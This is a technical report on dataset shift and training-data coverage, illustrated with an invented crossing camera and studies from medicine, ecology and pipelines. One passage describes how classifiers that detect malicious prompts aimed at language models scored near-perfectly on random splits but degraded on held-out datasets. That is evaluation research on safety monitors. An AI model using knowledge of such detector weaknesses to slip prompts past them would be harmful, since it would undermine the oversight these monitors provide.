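# Diagnosing machine-learning failures in deployment by how well training data cover real inputs

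## Inputs, covariates and the difference between test data and real use

A machine-learning classifier sorts inputs into categories. It learns from examples labeled with the correct category, and its developers normally test it on more examples of the same kind before anyone relies on it. A classifier can do well on that test and still do badly in use, often because real inputs arise under conditions, or combinations of conditions, that the examples lacked.

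Comparing real inputs with the training examples can expose such gaps and sometimes points to the cause of a failure. This comparison has no single standard method or name, but researchers have developed parts of it in several fields: the study of dataset shift (changes in the data between training and use), regression diagnostics, chemistry, ecology, simulation-based physics and the control of artificial hands. These fields use terms inconsistently, so this section defines them first.

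In an invented example, a city mounts a camera over a pedestrian crossing, and a classifier decides from each picture whether somebody is waiting to cross. The developers collected all their pictures between ten in the morning and three in the afternoon, but in November the crossing is busiest at dusk.

### Inputs, features and covariates

The input, written x, is the picture, which a computer stores as a long list of pixel values. The label, y, is the correct answer, either that somebody is waiting or that nobody is. A feature is a number taken or computed from the input that a model can use, such as a raw pixel value, the average brightness or the sharpness of the edges.

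Machine learning often uses "covariate" as another name for an input feature, and in that sense the covariates of a crossing picture are its pixels. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, start from a set of "features or covariates x". Amos Storkey does much the same in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, and *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) still uses "covariate X" for the input.

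We also need a word for circumstances such as dusk, which affects all the pixels at once. From here on, this report uses "covariate" in a wider sense, to mean any condition or property on which the input or the correct answer depends, whether or not anyone recorded it. Lighting, the weather, the height of the camera and the age of the person waiting are all covariates. Average brightness is a feature, and only a rough guide to lighting, because a black van that fills the frame at noon also makes the picture dark.

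Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) include the same idea in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* by adding a group of unrecorded variables, Z, to the inputs X and the answers Y. These variables may affect X, Y, both, or how the data were collected. In one of their examples, the physical state of a person wearing a health-monitoring device affects the readings, but the device does not log it.

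Developers can sometimes recover a covariate that they failed to record. If the camera stored no clock time, they could train a second model to estimate the sun's height from each picture. This estimate is a predicted feature, meaning a feature or covariate value that an auxiliary model produces instead of one recorded directly. It includes the auxiliary model's errors.

The training distribution is how often each input, and each combination of covariates, occurs in the data the model learned from. In the training data for the crossing, dry noons are common, wet noons are occasional and dusk is absent. The deployment inputs are the pictures the system receives once it is running, usually without labels.

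### Three ways the data can change

Write p(x, y) for the joint distribution: how often each picture occurs together with each answer. It splits into two factors,

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x),

where p(x) is how often the picture x turns up and p(y|x) is the probability of the answer y given that picture. For a sharp noon picture, the probability that somebody is waiting lies close to 0 or 1. For a blurred one it might be 0.6. The same joint distribution also splits the other way round, as p(y) p(x|y): how common each answer is, times how pictures with that answer tend to look. Dataset shift is any difference in p(x, y) between training and use. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sets out the main kinds of shift as the replacement of one factor while the other stays fixed.

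In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) stays the same. The name uses "covariates" in the narrow sense, to mean the inputs. Storkey's example is predicting a person's risk of lung cancer in five years' time from their recent smoking. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke heavily, but the risk for a person with given smoking habits stays the same.

Covariate shift should therefore do no harm to a model that has p(y|x) exactly right, as Storkey argues. Real models only approximate p(y|x), and they approximate it worst where they had few training examples. Accuracy can also fall because the new inputs are harder to classify. Moreno-Torres and colleagues give a toy problem with a single numerical input x and p(y=1|x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x/0.2)), so the answer is close to certain except near x = 0. Their training inputs form two clusters, around −2 and 2, each with variance 0.5, and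 in use the clusters move to −1 and 1. On those figures, the share of inputs within 0.2 of zero rises from about 0.5% to about 8%, so even a model that used the exact formula would make more mistakes.

In label shift, also called prior probability shift or target shift, p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays the same. The usual example is medical diagnosis, which the textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* in Dive into Deep Learning uses. A disease becomes more common, but its symptoms stay the same. At the crossing, label shift would mean that more people wait at rush hour but look no different in the pictures.

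Label shift also changes p(y|x), by Bayes' rule. Suppose a certain smudge appears in 2% of the pictures with somebody waiting and 1% of the pictures without. If somebody is waiting in 10% of all pictures, a picture with the smudge has an 18% chance of showing somebody waiting. If somebody is waiting in half of all pictures, the chance is 67%.

Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and answer that a change in how common the answers are cannot fully explain. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of soft drinks, where the correct name for the same drink depends on the part of the United States. The crossing would undergo concept shift if the city decided that a cyclist standing beside a bicycle now counts as a waiting pedestrian. Gruber and colleagues cite a measured case in which experts from different institutes assigned occupation codes to the same job descriptions and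 agreed 57% of the time. Pairs from within one institute agreed about 71% or 84% of the time, depending on the institute. A model that learned one institute's coding habits would therefore get some codes wrong by another institute's standards.

Some authors define "concept shift" more strictly than others. For problems where the input determines the answer, Moreno-Torres and colleagues use the term only when p(y|x) changes and p(x) stays the same. They put changes in both into a separate class, which in 2012 they considered impossible to solve. The looser usage, which covers any change in p(y|x), is more convenient for diagnosis because the rule rarely changes without the inputs changing too. Under either definition, concept shift is the worst kind of shift to face. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) explains that no learning procedure can be robust to arbitrary changes in the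 relation it is trying to learn.

Whether dusk counts as covariate shift depends on where the labels come from. If annotators judge each picture from the picture alone, the same pixels get the same label at any hour, so p(y|x) does not change and dusk brings covariate shift. Gruber and colleagues reason this way about a photographer who trains a model on animal pictures from Europe and takes it on safari. In theory, she need not worry if she has unlimited data, but in practice the model will have learned little about the rarer animals, and nothing about zebras if no training picture had one.

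Now suppose that a pressure plate in the pavement supplies the labels. Some dark smears are shadows and some are people, and the mix depends on the light. Say that one particular smear is a person one time in ten at noon and six times in ten at dusk. A classifier that learned only from noon pictures should put the probability at 0.1, and at dusk the right figure is 0.6. Gruber and colleagues have the general formula, with z for the unrecorded condition:

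p(y|x) = Σ p(y|x, z) p(z|x), summed over z.

At the crossing, only the lighting z changed, while p(y|x, z) stayed the same. Because the model did not receive the lighting as an input, this change appears as a change in p(y|x).

Storkey uses a separate term, domain shift, for changes in how a measurement represents the thing measured, such as when a camera moves from a well-lit place to a badly lit one. The answer still depends on the scene, but the light and lens now turn the scene into pixels differently. The definitions themselves also have a problem. If the training data included no dusk pictures, they define no p(y|x) for such pictures, so calling it "unchanged" means little. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* avoids this problem by matching the training inputs to the deployment inputs with the least total movement of one set onto the other, then comparing the answers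 within each match. The definitions still needed repair in 2026, which is a good reason not to rely heavily on the labels "covariate" and "concept".

### Accuracy, AUC and the held-out test set

Accuracy is the share of inputs for which the model's answer matches the label. Many classifiers first produce a score, such as 0.9 for "probably somebody waiting", and a cut-off turns the score into an answer. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores rank positive cases above negative ones, without using a cut-off. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one (ties count half), so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

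Suppose a classifier gives scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two pictures with somebody waiting, and 0.6 and 0.1 to two empty ones. With a cut-off of 0.5, it gets two of the four right, so its accuracy is 50%. The occupied picture scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of one occupied and one empty picture, so the AUC is 0.75. Both figures average over all the pictures, so either can hide a failure on some of them.

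To estimate these figures fairly, developers keep back part of their labelled data, train on the rest, and score the model on the part they kept back: the held-out test set. Usually they choose it at random. This guards against a model that has merely memorised its examples. It offers no protection against a gap in the collection, because a random split gives both parts the same distribution. The crossing's held-out pictures are all daylight pictures. (Readers of the literature should watch the word "test", which Moreno-Torres and colleagues use for the environment where the classifier will work. Gruber and colleagues keep testing and deployment apart, and that is the safer habit.)

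The tutorial *Covariate shift*, on gael-varoquaux.info, simulates a difference between test data and real use with hospital records from the PhysioNet sepsis data. Its "study" population of 15,000 patients is weighted towards people who reached intensive care after a long stay on a ward, and its "target" population of 8,000 towards people admitted to intensive care at once. The tutorial trains two models on 70% of the study patients and tests them on the other 30% and on the target population. A linear model had an AUC of 0.59 on the held-out study patients and 0.50, the level of chance, on the target population. It also predicted an average sepsis risk of 3.0% in the target population, where 5.0% of patients had sepsis. Gradient boosting, a more flexible model, had an AUC of 0.60 on the held-out patients and 0.58 on the target population.

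Neither model was good to begin with, and the shift is artificial. Still, no one could have predicted the linear model's collapse from its held-out score. The flexible model's result matters just as much for diagnosis, because the inputs had shifted by the same amount for both models and only the linear one failed.

Training data can differ from real inputs because of who supplied them. Dive into Deep Learning describes a startup, advised by some of the book's contributors, that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The startup had blood samples from patients and collected healthy samples from university students. The advisers explained that a classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly, but that the groups also differed in age, hormone levels, diet and much else. Held-out samples from the same groups would have had the same flaw.

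Accuracy in use is hard to measure because, as Gruber and colleagues point out, the correct answer y is typically unavailable at the time of prediction. It may take years to learn, as with a prediction of five-year cancer risk, or it may never be known. A lender who turns down an applicant, for example, will not find out whether that person would have repaid. People could label pictures from the live feed, but ongoing labelling costs money, and most of the feed will go unlabelled.

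### What unlabelled inputs leave open

Developers diagnosing failures in a deployed model have the trained model, its labelled training data and a growing set of unlabelled inputs from real use. What can and can't they learn from those unlabelled inputs about why the model fails?

Without any labels, we can compare the live pictures with the training pictures and find that the live ones are darker, or that rain at dusk occurs weekly in use but is absent from training. We can't tell from the pictures alone whether the classifier gets them wrong. Dive into Deep Learning gives the extreme case, in which every cat becomes a "dog" overnight and every dog a "cat", but the pictures stay the same, so nobody could detect the change from them.

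Milder cases are ambiguous too, because the same live pictures can fit both label shift and covariate shift exactly. Suppose the developers have 1,000 labelled pictures, half of which show somebody waiting, and a program flags a tall dark shape in 400 of the occupied pictures and 100 of the empty ones. In 1,000 live pictures, it flags 650. Under label shift, the shape still appears in 80% of occupied pictures and 20% of empty ones, so 750 of the live pictures must be occupied (600 flags come from those and 50 from the rest). Under covariate shift, 80% of flagged pictures and 20% of unflagged ones are still occupied, so about 590 of the live pictures are occupied (520 flagged and 70 unflagged).

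Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, notes that many joint distributions of inputs and answers fit the same observed inputs perfectly. No amount of unlabelled data can distinguish them, so the analyst has to rule some out by assumption. These assumptions often come from causal knowledge. Analysts tend to assume covariate shift when the input causes the answer, and label shift when the answer causes the input.

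At the crossing, a person's presence causes the dark shape, which favours label shift. But dusk also changes how a person looks to the camera, so p(x|y) changes too and neither assumption holds. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) describes a looser assumption, sparse joint shift, in which the labels and a few features z may change together, provided the remaining features keep the same distribution given y and z. With the lighting as z, this would suit the crossing rather well, but the developers would need at least a few labelled dusk pictures to learn how a waiting person looks at dusk, and they have none.

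## What classification scores conceal

Suppose the developers of the crossing camera collect enough labelled dusk pictures to make up 5% of a new test set, and the classifier scores 95.1% on it. The classifier could still be close to useless on a November evening, and its accuracy score can hide this for three reasons. Accuracy averages over whatever mix of conditions the test set contains. It depends only on which side of a boundary each input falls on, so it doesn't measure how far the input's features have moved. And most test sets come from the same source as the training data, so they have the same gaps.

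### An average over a mix of conditions

If every test picture belongs to exactly one condition, then

accuracy = Σ (share of the condition) × (accuracy in it), summed over the conditions.

Suppose the classifier gets 98% of the daylight pictures and 40% of the dusk pictures right. When 5% of the pictures come from dusk, its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.951. In November, half of the live pictures come from dusk, and overall accuracy falls to 0.50 × 0.98 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.69. The drop comes entirely from the larger share of dusk pictures, since the classifier is no worse than before in either kind of light.

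Nobody can work out a classifier's accuracy on daylight and dusk pictures from only its overall score and the share of each kind. With 5% dusk pictures, a classifier that gets every daylight picture and 2% of the dusk ones right scores 95.1%, but so does one that gets 94.8% of the daylight pictures and every dusk picture right. With equal shares, the first would score 51% and the second 97%.

Reporting accuracy separately for each condition helps a lot, but it requires that someone recorded the condition, and estimates for rare conditions are imprecise. A test set of 1,000 pictures would include only 50 from dusk. If the classifier got 20 of them right, its true accuracy at dusk could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 54%. The estimate also applies to November only if the test set's dusk pictures resemble November's, which they won't if the developers collected them on dry evenings.

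A study of image classifiers, *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022), found this kind of change in the mix without recorded conditions. It grouped test images by a "confusion score" computed from a model's class probabilities. Error rates rose with the score, and the shifted test sets had higher average scores than the ordinary one. The study identifies the larger share of harder images as a major source of the drop in accuracy.

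### Right or wrong, but not by how much

Suppose the crossing classifier relies on one feature, the contrast between the tallest shape and the pavement behind it. In summer, the occupied pictures have contrasts between 40 and 60 and the empty ones between 5 and 15. The classifier outputs "somebody is waiting" when the contrast is above 25, so its accuracy is 100%. By September, weaker light has cut every contrast by a third. The occupied pictures now range from about 27 to 40, and accuracy is still 100%. If contrast falls by another third, they will range from about 18 to 27, and the classifier will miss most of the people waiting.

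Contrast in the occupied pictures fell further in the first step than in the second, but only the second affected accuracy. The AUC stays at 1 through both steps, even as the classifier fails, because every occupied picture still has more contrast than every empty one. Anyone tracking average contrast on the unlabelled live feed would have noticed the change in September.

Scores that take account of a model's confidence can disagree sharply with accuracy. One such score is perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to the correct answers. Two models that each get nine answers out of ten right can have different perplexities. If one gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 in the nine cases it gets right and 0.4 in the tenth, its perplexity is 1.2. If the other gives 0.99 in the nine and 0.0001 in the tenth, its perplexity is 2.5. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right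 from Wrong* (2026) compared accuracy and perplexity on saved versions of a model from different stages of its training. On data like the training data, versions with better accuracy also had better perplexity. On shifted data, the version with the best accuracy had one of the worst perplexities, because the model had become more confident in its wrong answers as well as its right ones.

Perplexity is calculated from a model's outputs and needs labels. It doesn't measure the distance between new inputs and the training data. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) trained 50 versions of a radar-image classifier and measured, for each version, the share of test images that fell close to the training images in the network's internal features. The correlation between that share and accuracy was statistically significant on only one of the radar datasets,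 where it was between 0.30 and 0.36. Fifty models are too few to rule out weak correlations on the other datasets, but a strong one would have shown up.

Accuracy and measurements of the features can't replace each other. Similarly, in artificial hands, accuracy on recorded signals is different from usability, and a fitted curve can have the wrong shape and still classify every case correctly.

### Test data with the same gaps as the training data

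If neither the training data nor the test data include dusk, its share in the mixture formula is zero, so accuracy at dusk doesn't affect the sum. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) proves that a model can have the lowest possible average error over the entire training distribution, and be nearly perfect there, yet fail on another.

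*Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) uses hair colour to illustrate the problem. If every training photograph shows a person with black hair, the model's predicted probabilities drop for people with grey hair. If hair colour correlates with gender in the training photographs and the correlation is reversed in the test photographs, the model's predictions reverse too. A model that relied on hair colour would still score well on held-out photographs from the original collection.

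Developers can look for such failures by holding out a whole source of data for testing instead of a random sample. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) did this with classifiers that detect malicious prompts, which try to get harmful material from a language model or give it unauthorised instructions. The study pooled 18 datasets, reduced to 17 by merging two closely related ones, with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The main classifier was a logistic regression on the internal activations of Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B.

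Fomin first used ordinary cross-validation, which splits the pooled prompts at random into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. The AUC was 0.996, and official test sets from six of the same sources gave 0.997. Fomin then trained on all but one dataset and tested on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. The AUC over all these predictions was 0.912. For three other language models, the AUC was at least 0.998 with cross-validation and between 0.829 and 0.920 when whole datasets were left out.

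Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one dataset but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another, although the two figures in each pair come from different samples of prompts. When whole datasets were left out of training, the classifier averaged 81.8% accuracy. That average includes 99.6% on a collection of harmless instructions and 42.8% on a collection of harmful requests.

The classifiers may have learned to recognise the datasets. Six of the 17 contained only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so recognising a prompt's source would often reveal its label. A separate classifier could identify the source 96.6% of the time from features extracted from the activations. But when Fomin removed 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, the AUC changed by only 0.1 percentage points, and datasets containing both kinds of prompt also showed a large gap. Fomin does not claim that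 these shortcuts cause the gap. The study demonstrates the failure convincingly, but it doesn't establish the cause or how large the gap would be in real use, because live prompts could be more or less like the training data than a left-out dataset is.

When measurements are taken over time, developers can hold out a continuous period for testing. Liu, Guan and Wei (2026) did this in *Data-Driven Pressure Sensor Subset Selection for Long-Distance Water Transfer Pipelines*. They studied how few pressure sensors the operator of a 122 km pipeline in northeast China needs if a model reconstructs the other readings. They used 7,239 hourly snapshots from 60 sensors over 302 days and scored the reconstructions by R², which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for one no better than predicting each sensor's average, and negative for anything worse.

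When they split the hours at random, 70% for training and 30% for testing, 15 sensors were enough for an R² of 0.982. They then cut the record into five consecutive blocks, trained on four and tested on the remaining one. With 15 sensors, the average R² over the five blocks was between −2.1 and −3.0, depending on how they chose the sensors. The highest R² on any block was 0.313.

Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to the pipeline's roughly dozen operating states. A random split puts hours from every state in both the training and test sets, but a two-month test block may contain a state that is missing from the other eight months. Scores collapsed similarly under all four ways of choosing sensors, so the choice of sensors wasn't the cause. The size of the negative values matters less, because R² compares the error with the variation in pressure inside the test block and can be very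 low when pressure is steady, even if the error is moderate. Liu and colleagues also designed the test to be harsh. But an operator who installs the model in August will use it in September, and a random split gives no evidence of how it will perform in a new month.

### When test accuracy does track accuracy on new data

Test accuracy still has value. The best evidence for this comes from *Accuracy on the Line*, in which Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and measured each one's accuracy on both ordinary and shifted test data. On many shifts, the models fell almost exactly on a line when one accuracy was plotted against the other. R², which here measures how tightly the points fit the line, was 0.996 for 219 models trained on ImageNet photographs and tested on a fresh collection made the same way. It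 was 0.984 for 162 models that classify satellite images, tested on later years. More recent work on language models assumes such a link. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) removes the effect of ordinary test performance before comparing scores on different shifted datasets.

The line rarely matches equal accuracy, so a model usually loses accuracy on the new data, but by a predictable amount. Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why. Suppose the inputs from two classes form two round Gaussian clouds in a space with many dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and also pushes their centres in a random direction. For a linear classifier that does not depend on that direction,

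Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If α/γ is 0.7, a model with 95% accuracy on the old data gets about 87.5% on the new, and a model with 99% gets about 95%. The better model stays better.

This works because a random change in a space with thousands of dimensions almost entirely misses the few directions that the classifier relies on. The theory also requires the data to keep the same pattern of variation. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise to small photographs. Noise spread equally in all directions gave an R² of 0.44, while noise with the same pattern of variation as the photographs gave 0.93.

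Real shifts can act on exactly the features a model uses, as fading light does on contrast at the crossing. A bad case in the same study involved tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data, which stained and scanned its samples differently. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on slides from the new one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the trend, so that models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse on shifted data.

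The most direct challenge comes from *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025). Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays to decide whether an image shows any abnormality, then tested them on 71,433 X-rays from a fifth. The models' accuracy on the old data and their accuracy over all the new images had a correlation of about 0.86, much as Miller and colleagues would expect.

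An optimiser then searched for a large subset of the new X-rays on which the correlation was as low as possible. On a subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, it was negative (the paper gives −0.60 in one place and −0.46 in another). On many smaller subsets it was below −0.9. Models that did better at the original hospitals tended to do worse on these subsets. For instance, the paper reports that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, or with an enlarged central chest cavity.

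The mixture formula shows how both correlations can be true. Suppose model A is 98% accurate on a quarter of the new patients and 78% accurate on the rest, while model B is 70% and 82% accurate on the same groups. A is more accurate overall, at 83% to 79%, but B is more accurate for three-quarters of the patients.

A search this flexible might find a strange subset in any dataset, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose each subset using some of the models and measured the correlation on others. The reversal persisted, though weaker, even when the other models had entirely different architectures. Large random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. Small subsets of the most often misclassified images mostly had a correlation near zero or weakly negative, so difficulty alone doesn't account for the reversal. These controls make it hard to dismiss the result as chance. Still, in their conference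 abstract they claim only that the positive correlation "can be an artifact" of averaging over different kinds of example, and in one of their other datasets the reversed subset was only 6% of the data.

The result is also easy to overstate. In Jarvis (2026), *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an MIT news report, Ghassemi says that the best model on average could be the worst one for 6–75% of the new data. A correlation of −0.60 supports only the weaker claim that the models' rankings tend to reverse, and the best model need not come last. A reversed ranking also doesn't mean that every model fails. On the tissue slides, all the models stayed above chance on the selected subsets.

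Given these findings, developers with no better information can reasonably use accuracy on the line to choose between models, but it is poor evidence that the chosen model is safe for a particular group of patients. Developers also can't use the line to predict how far accuracy will drop until someone has labelled enough shifted data to fit it. The optimiser needs labels too. When Salaudeen and colleagues instead picked the images farthest from the training data in the features of CLIP, a general-purpose image model, the correlation was often positive, and they never found the strong reversals. Any diagnosis based on distance alone may therefore miss such reversals.

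### One score, several causes

Accuracy measures whether the classifier fails on a given mix of inputs, but does not identify the cause. Suppose accuracy at the crossing does fall to 69% in November. An equal mix of daylight and dusk would produce that figure. So would the old mix, with 5% dusk, if a dirty lens had cut daylight accuracy to 70.5%. A new rule about cyclists could also produce it.

Splitting the score by condition can show where a classifier fails, but not why. Suppose somebody is waiting in 60% of the dusk pictures. A classifier that answered "nobody" to every one would be right 40% of the time. It might do so because its training data contained no dusk pictures, in which case the developers should collect some. The pictures might instead be too dark for anyone to judge, and then the crossing needs a lamp or a better camera. Or the annotators might have mistaken lamp posts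 for people in the gloom, in which case the classifier is right more often than its score suggests and the labels need fixing.

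## When training data cover a real input

The developers of the crossing camera know when they took their training pictures, so they know they have none from dusk. Most gaps are less obvious. A picture from a drizzly afternoon in late September only partly resembles the training pictures, and the developers need a rule for deciding whether they have enough examples like it.

Covariate coverage is the degree to which the training data contain examples similar to the deployment inputs on stated covariates or features. An exact definition must specify which covariates to compare, how close two inputs must be to count as similar, and how many similar examples are enough.

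Statisticians also use "coverage" to mean how often a model's intervals contain the true value. A model that predicts house prices, for example, may give an interval of £200,000 to £240,000. *GeoConformal prediction* (2024) reports interval coverage of 93.67% for its own method on house prices, against at most 68.33% for bootstrap methods, which refit a model to resampled data. High interval coverage is no evidence that the training data cover a particular house. If the intervals contain the true price for 98% of flats and 38% of farmhouses, and one sale in twenty is a farmhouse and the rest are flats, overall interval coverage is still 95%.

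In software testing, code coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that run during the tests. A neural network usually does the same arithmetic on every picture, so testing it on a single picture taken at noon can run almost all of its code without showing how well it handles pictures taken at dusk.

### Ranges and hulls

Suppose the developers record two covariates for each picture: light, on a scale from 0 (dark) to 10 (noon), and rain, in millimetres an hour. Their daytime pictures have light between 8 and 10 and rain from 0 to 10. They then add pictures from dry nights, with light between 0 and 1.

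The weakest definition of coverage requires only that each covariate lie between its lowest and highest training values. Light now runs from 0 to 10, so a picture taken at dusk in heavy rain, with light 4 and rain 8, counts as covered. But all the developers' pictures of heavy rain were taken in bright daylight. A range check tests each covariate separately, so it misses combinations that are absent from the training data, which are discussed in a later section.

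A stricter definition uses the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the training points. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. One edge of the hull runs from light 0 and rain 0 to light 8 and rain 10, so at light 4 the hull extends only up to rain 5, and the dusk picture in heavy rain falls outside it. The hull does include a dusk picture in drizzle, with light 4 and rain 2, even though no training picture has light between 1 and 8.

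Hulls fail in a different way when inputs have many features. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem about points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, a new point almost never falls inside the hull of N earlier points unless N exceeds about 2^(d/2)/d. For d = 100, that is about 11 trillion points.

They also used a trained network's internal features to check whether 100,000 ImageNet test photographs fell inside the hull of a million training photographs. The share inside was 90% with 10 randomly chosen features, 26% with 20, and 1% with 30. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) found that every test image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, was outside the training hull, though not far outside. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*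 (2020) proposes the hull as a check but acknowledges that the check becomes useless once inputs have more dimensions than there are training examples.

Networks classify most of these test photographs correctly, so a check that flags nearly all of them is no use as a warning. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that whether an input lies inside the hull is a poor guide to a model's performance on new data. They are right, but their result doesn't show that models cope with unfamiliar inputs, because the test photographs came from the same collections as the training ones. An input can be outside the hull and still closely resemble the training data. For example, if all the training points lie on a circle, any new point on the circle falls outside the polygon that joins them, however close it is to its neighbours.

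### Neighbours and density

Asudeh, Shahbazi and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Insufficient Data Coverage for Ordinal Continuous-Valued Attributes*, count neighbours instead. They rescale each covariate to run from 0 to 1 and ask the user to choose a distance ρ and a number k. The training data cover an input q if

(number of training examples within ρ of q) ≥ k,

where distance is the ordinary straight-line kind. On this scale, the drizzly dusk picture lies at (0.4, 0.2). The nearest training pictures are night ones, about 0.36 away, so with ρ = 0.1 it has no neighbours and the gap shows up.

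The number k matters as well as the distance. Suppose the developers had only one daytime picture with light 4 and rain 2, taken under a very black cloud. Drizzly dusk would then count as covered with k = 1 but not with k = 5. Asudeh and colleagues cite an earlier case in which a model trained on criminal records was more than 75% accurate overall but did worse than guessing for Hispanic women, because the training data included too few of them.

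The most demanding definition requires the estimated density of training data at the input to exceed some threshold. A common method, kernel density estimation, puts a small smooth bump K on each of the n training points and averages them:

estimated density at x = (1/n) Σ K(x − xᵢ), summed over the training points xᵢ.

Nearer examples count for more, with no sudden cut-off at ρ. But density is relative to the size of the dataset. If 1% of the training pictures lie close to an input, that could mean one picture out of 100 or 10,000 out of a million, so the developers still need a minimum count. Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of local training data point densities*, add that kernel estimates become impractical with many variables, because the computing time and memory they need grow rapidly.

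### The area of applicability

Ecologists need such a rule because they train models on data from scattered field sites and then map whole continents. One global map of soil nematodes, a kind of worm, includes predictions for central Africa, where its training data had no sites. In *Predicting into unknown space?*, Meyer and Pebesma (2021) proposed a way to mark where such a map can be trusted.

They first standardise each variable, by subtracting its training average and dividing by its standard deviation, then multiply it by its importance to the model. One measure of importance is how much the model's error grows when somebody shuffles that variable's values. Next, they find the distance from each new place to the nearest training site and divide it by the average distance between pairs of training sites:

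dissimilarity index = (distance to nearest training site) / (average distance between training sites).

These distances are all between environmental conditions, not places on the map. In one illustration, the nearest training site is 114.05 away and the average distance is 124.1, so the index is 0.92.

Meyer and Pebesma set the threshold using the parts that cross-validation splits the data into. They calculate the index for every training site, measuring to the nearest site in a different part, and take the highest value after removing outliers. New places at or below this threshold make up the area of applicability. They reason that the cross-validation error comes from predictions made across distances up to this threshold, so it is evidence only about places no further away. In 972 simulated mapping tasks, the average error inside the area was close to the cross-validation error, and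 the error outside was much higher.

The area of applicability depends on how the analyst does the cross-validation. In one simulation, 500 training sites lay in 50 tight clusters. Random cross-validation gave an error of 0.019 and a small area. Leaving out whole clusters gave an error of 0.036 and a much larger area. Both estimates were reasonable within their areas, where the true errors were 0.022 and 0.046, so an analyst who can tolerate the larger error can use the larger area.

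The threshold is also partly a convention. In an earlier preprint, Meyer and Pebesma (2020) used the 95th percentile of the training sites' index values, which was 0.59 in a simulated example. The published rule gave 0.64 in the same example, so a place with an index of 0.6 was outside the area under the preprint's rule but inside it under the published one.

Because the index uses only the nearest training site, one isolated site counts as much as a cluster of sites. Schumacher and colleagues therefore count all the training sites within the threshold. They tested this on a map of plant species richness in South America, using a model trained on 703 sites. Some places in the western Amazon resembled one training site but few others, so the index alone made them look better covered than they were. The R package CAST, described in *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction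 models* (2024), calculates the index, the area and the count.

### Shifts that leave no gap

In a dry July, nearly all the live pictures from the crossing would be bright and rainless. A statistical comparison would show a large difference from the training pictures, which include rain and night. But every live picture would still have plenty of training pictures like it. Coverage is asymmetric because it requires training examples near each live input, but not the reverse.

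An early monitoring system, which Ghanta, Subramanian and colleagues (2019), in *ML Health*, describe, built this asymmetry into a similarity score. For a feature with several categories, let p be each category's share of the training data and q its share of the live data. Then

similarity = Σ pq / Σ p², summed over the categories.

Suppose the training pictures are 60% sunny, 30% cloudy and 10% rainy. A live week that is 85% sunny, 10% cloudy and 5% rainy scores 1.18. A week that is 20% sunny, 20% cloudy and 60% rainy scores 0.52, because most of its pictures show rain, which was rare in training. In an example from Ghanta and colleagues, KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, was 0.34 both when a well-covered category became more common and when a poorly covered one did. The similarity score was 1.0 in the first case and 0.64 in the second.

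The score has a serious weakness, because common inputs can hide uncovered ones. A week with 90% sunny pictures and 10% snowy ones would score 1.17, although the training data contain no snow. The score also treats each feature separately, so, like a range check, it misses combinations of features that are absent from the training data. Developers would do better to judge each live input separately and report the share that the training data don't cover.

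### Blind-spot mass

Before the system goes live, there are no live inputs to judge. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, propose estimating in advance how much of real use will fall in poorly covered conditions. They divide the possible inputs into states, which are combinations of conditions such as "dusk, raining, umbrella". For a threshold τ, the blind-spot mass is

B(τ) = Σ P(x), summed over the states x with fewer than τ training examples,

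where P(x) is the probability of the state in use. Nobody knows P(x), least of all for states that have never turned up. For τ = 1, an estimator that I. J. Good published in 1953, now known as Good–Turing, gets round the problem.

The fraction f₁/n estimates the probability that the next input will belong to a state missing from the n training examples, where f₁ is the number of states that occur exactly once among them. The estimate comes from removing a training example at random and treating it as a new input. Its state is missing from the other n − 1 examples only if it was the sole example of that state, which has probability f₁/n.

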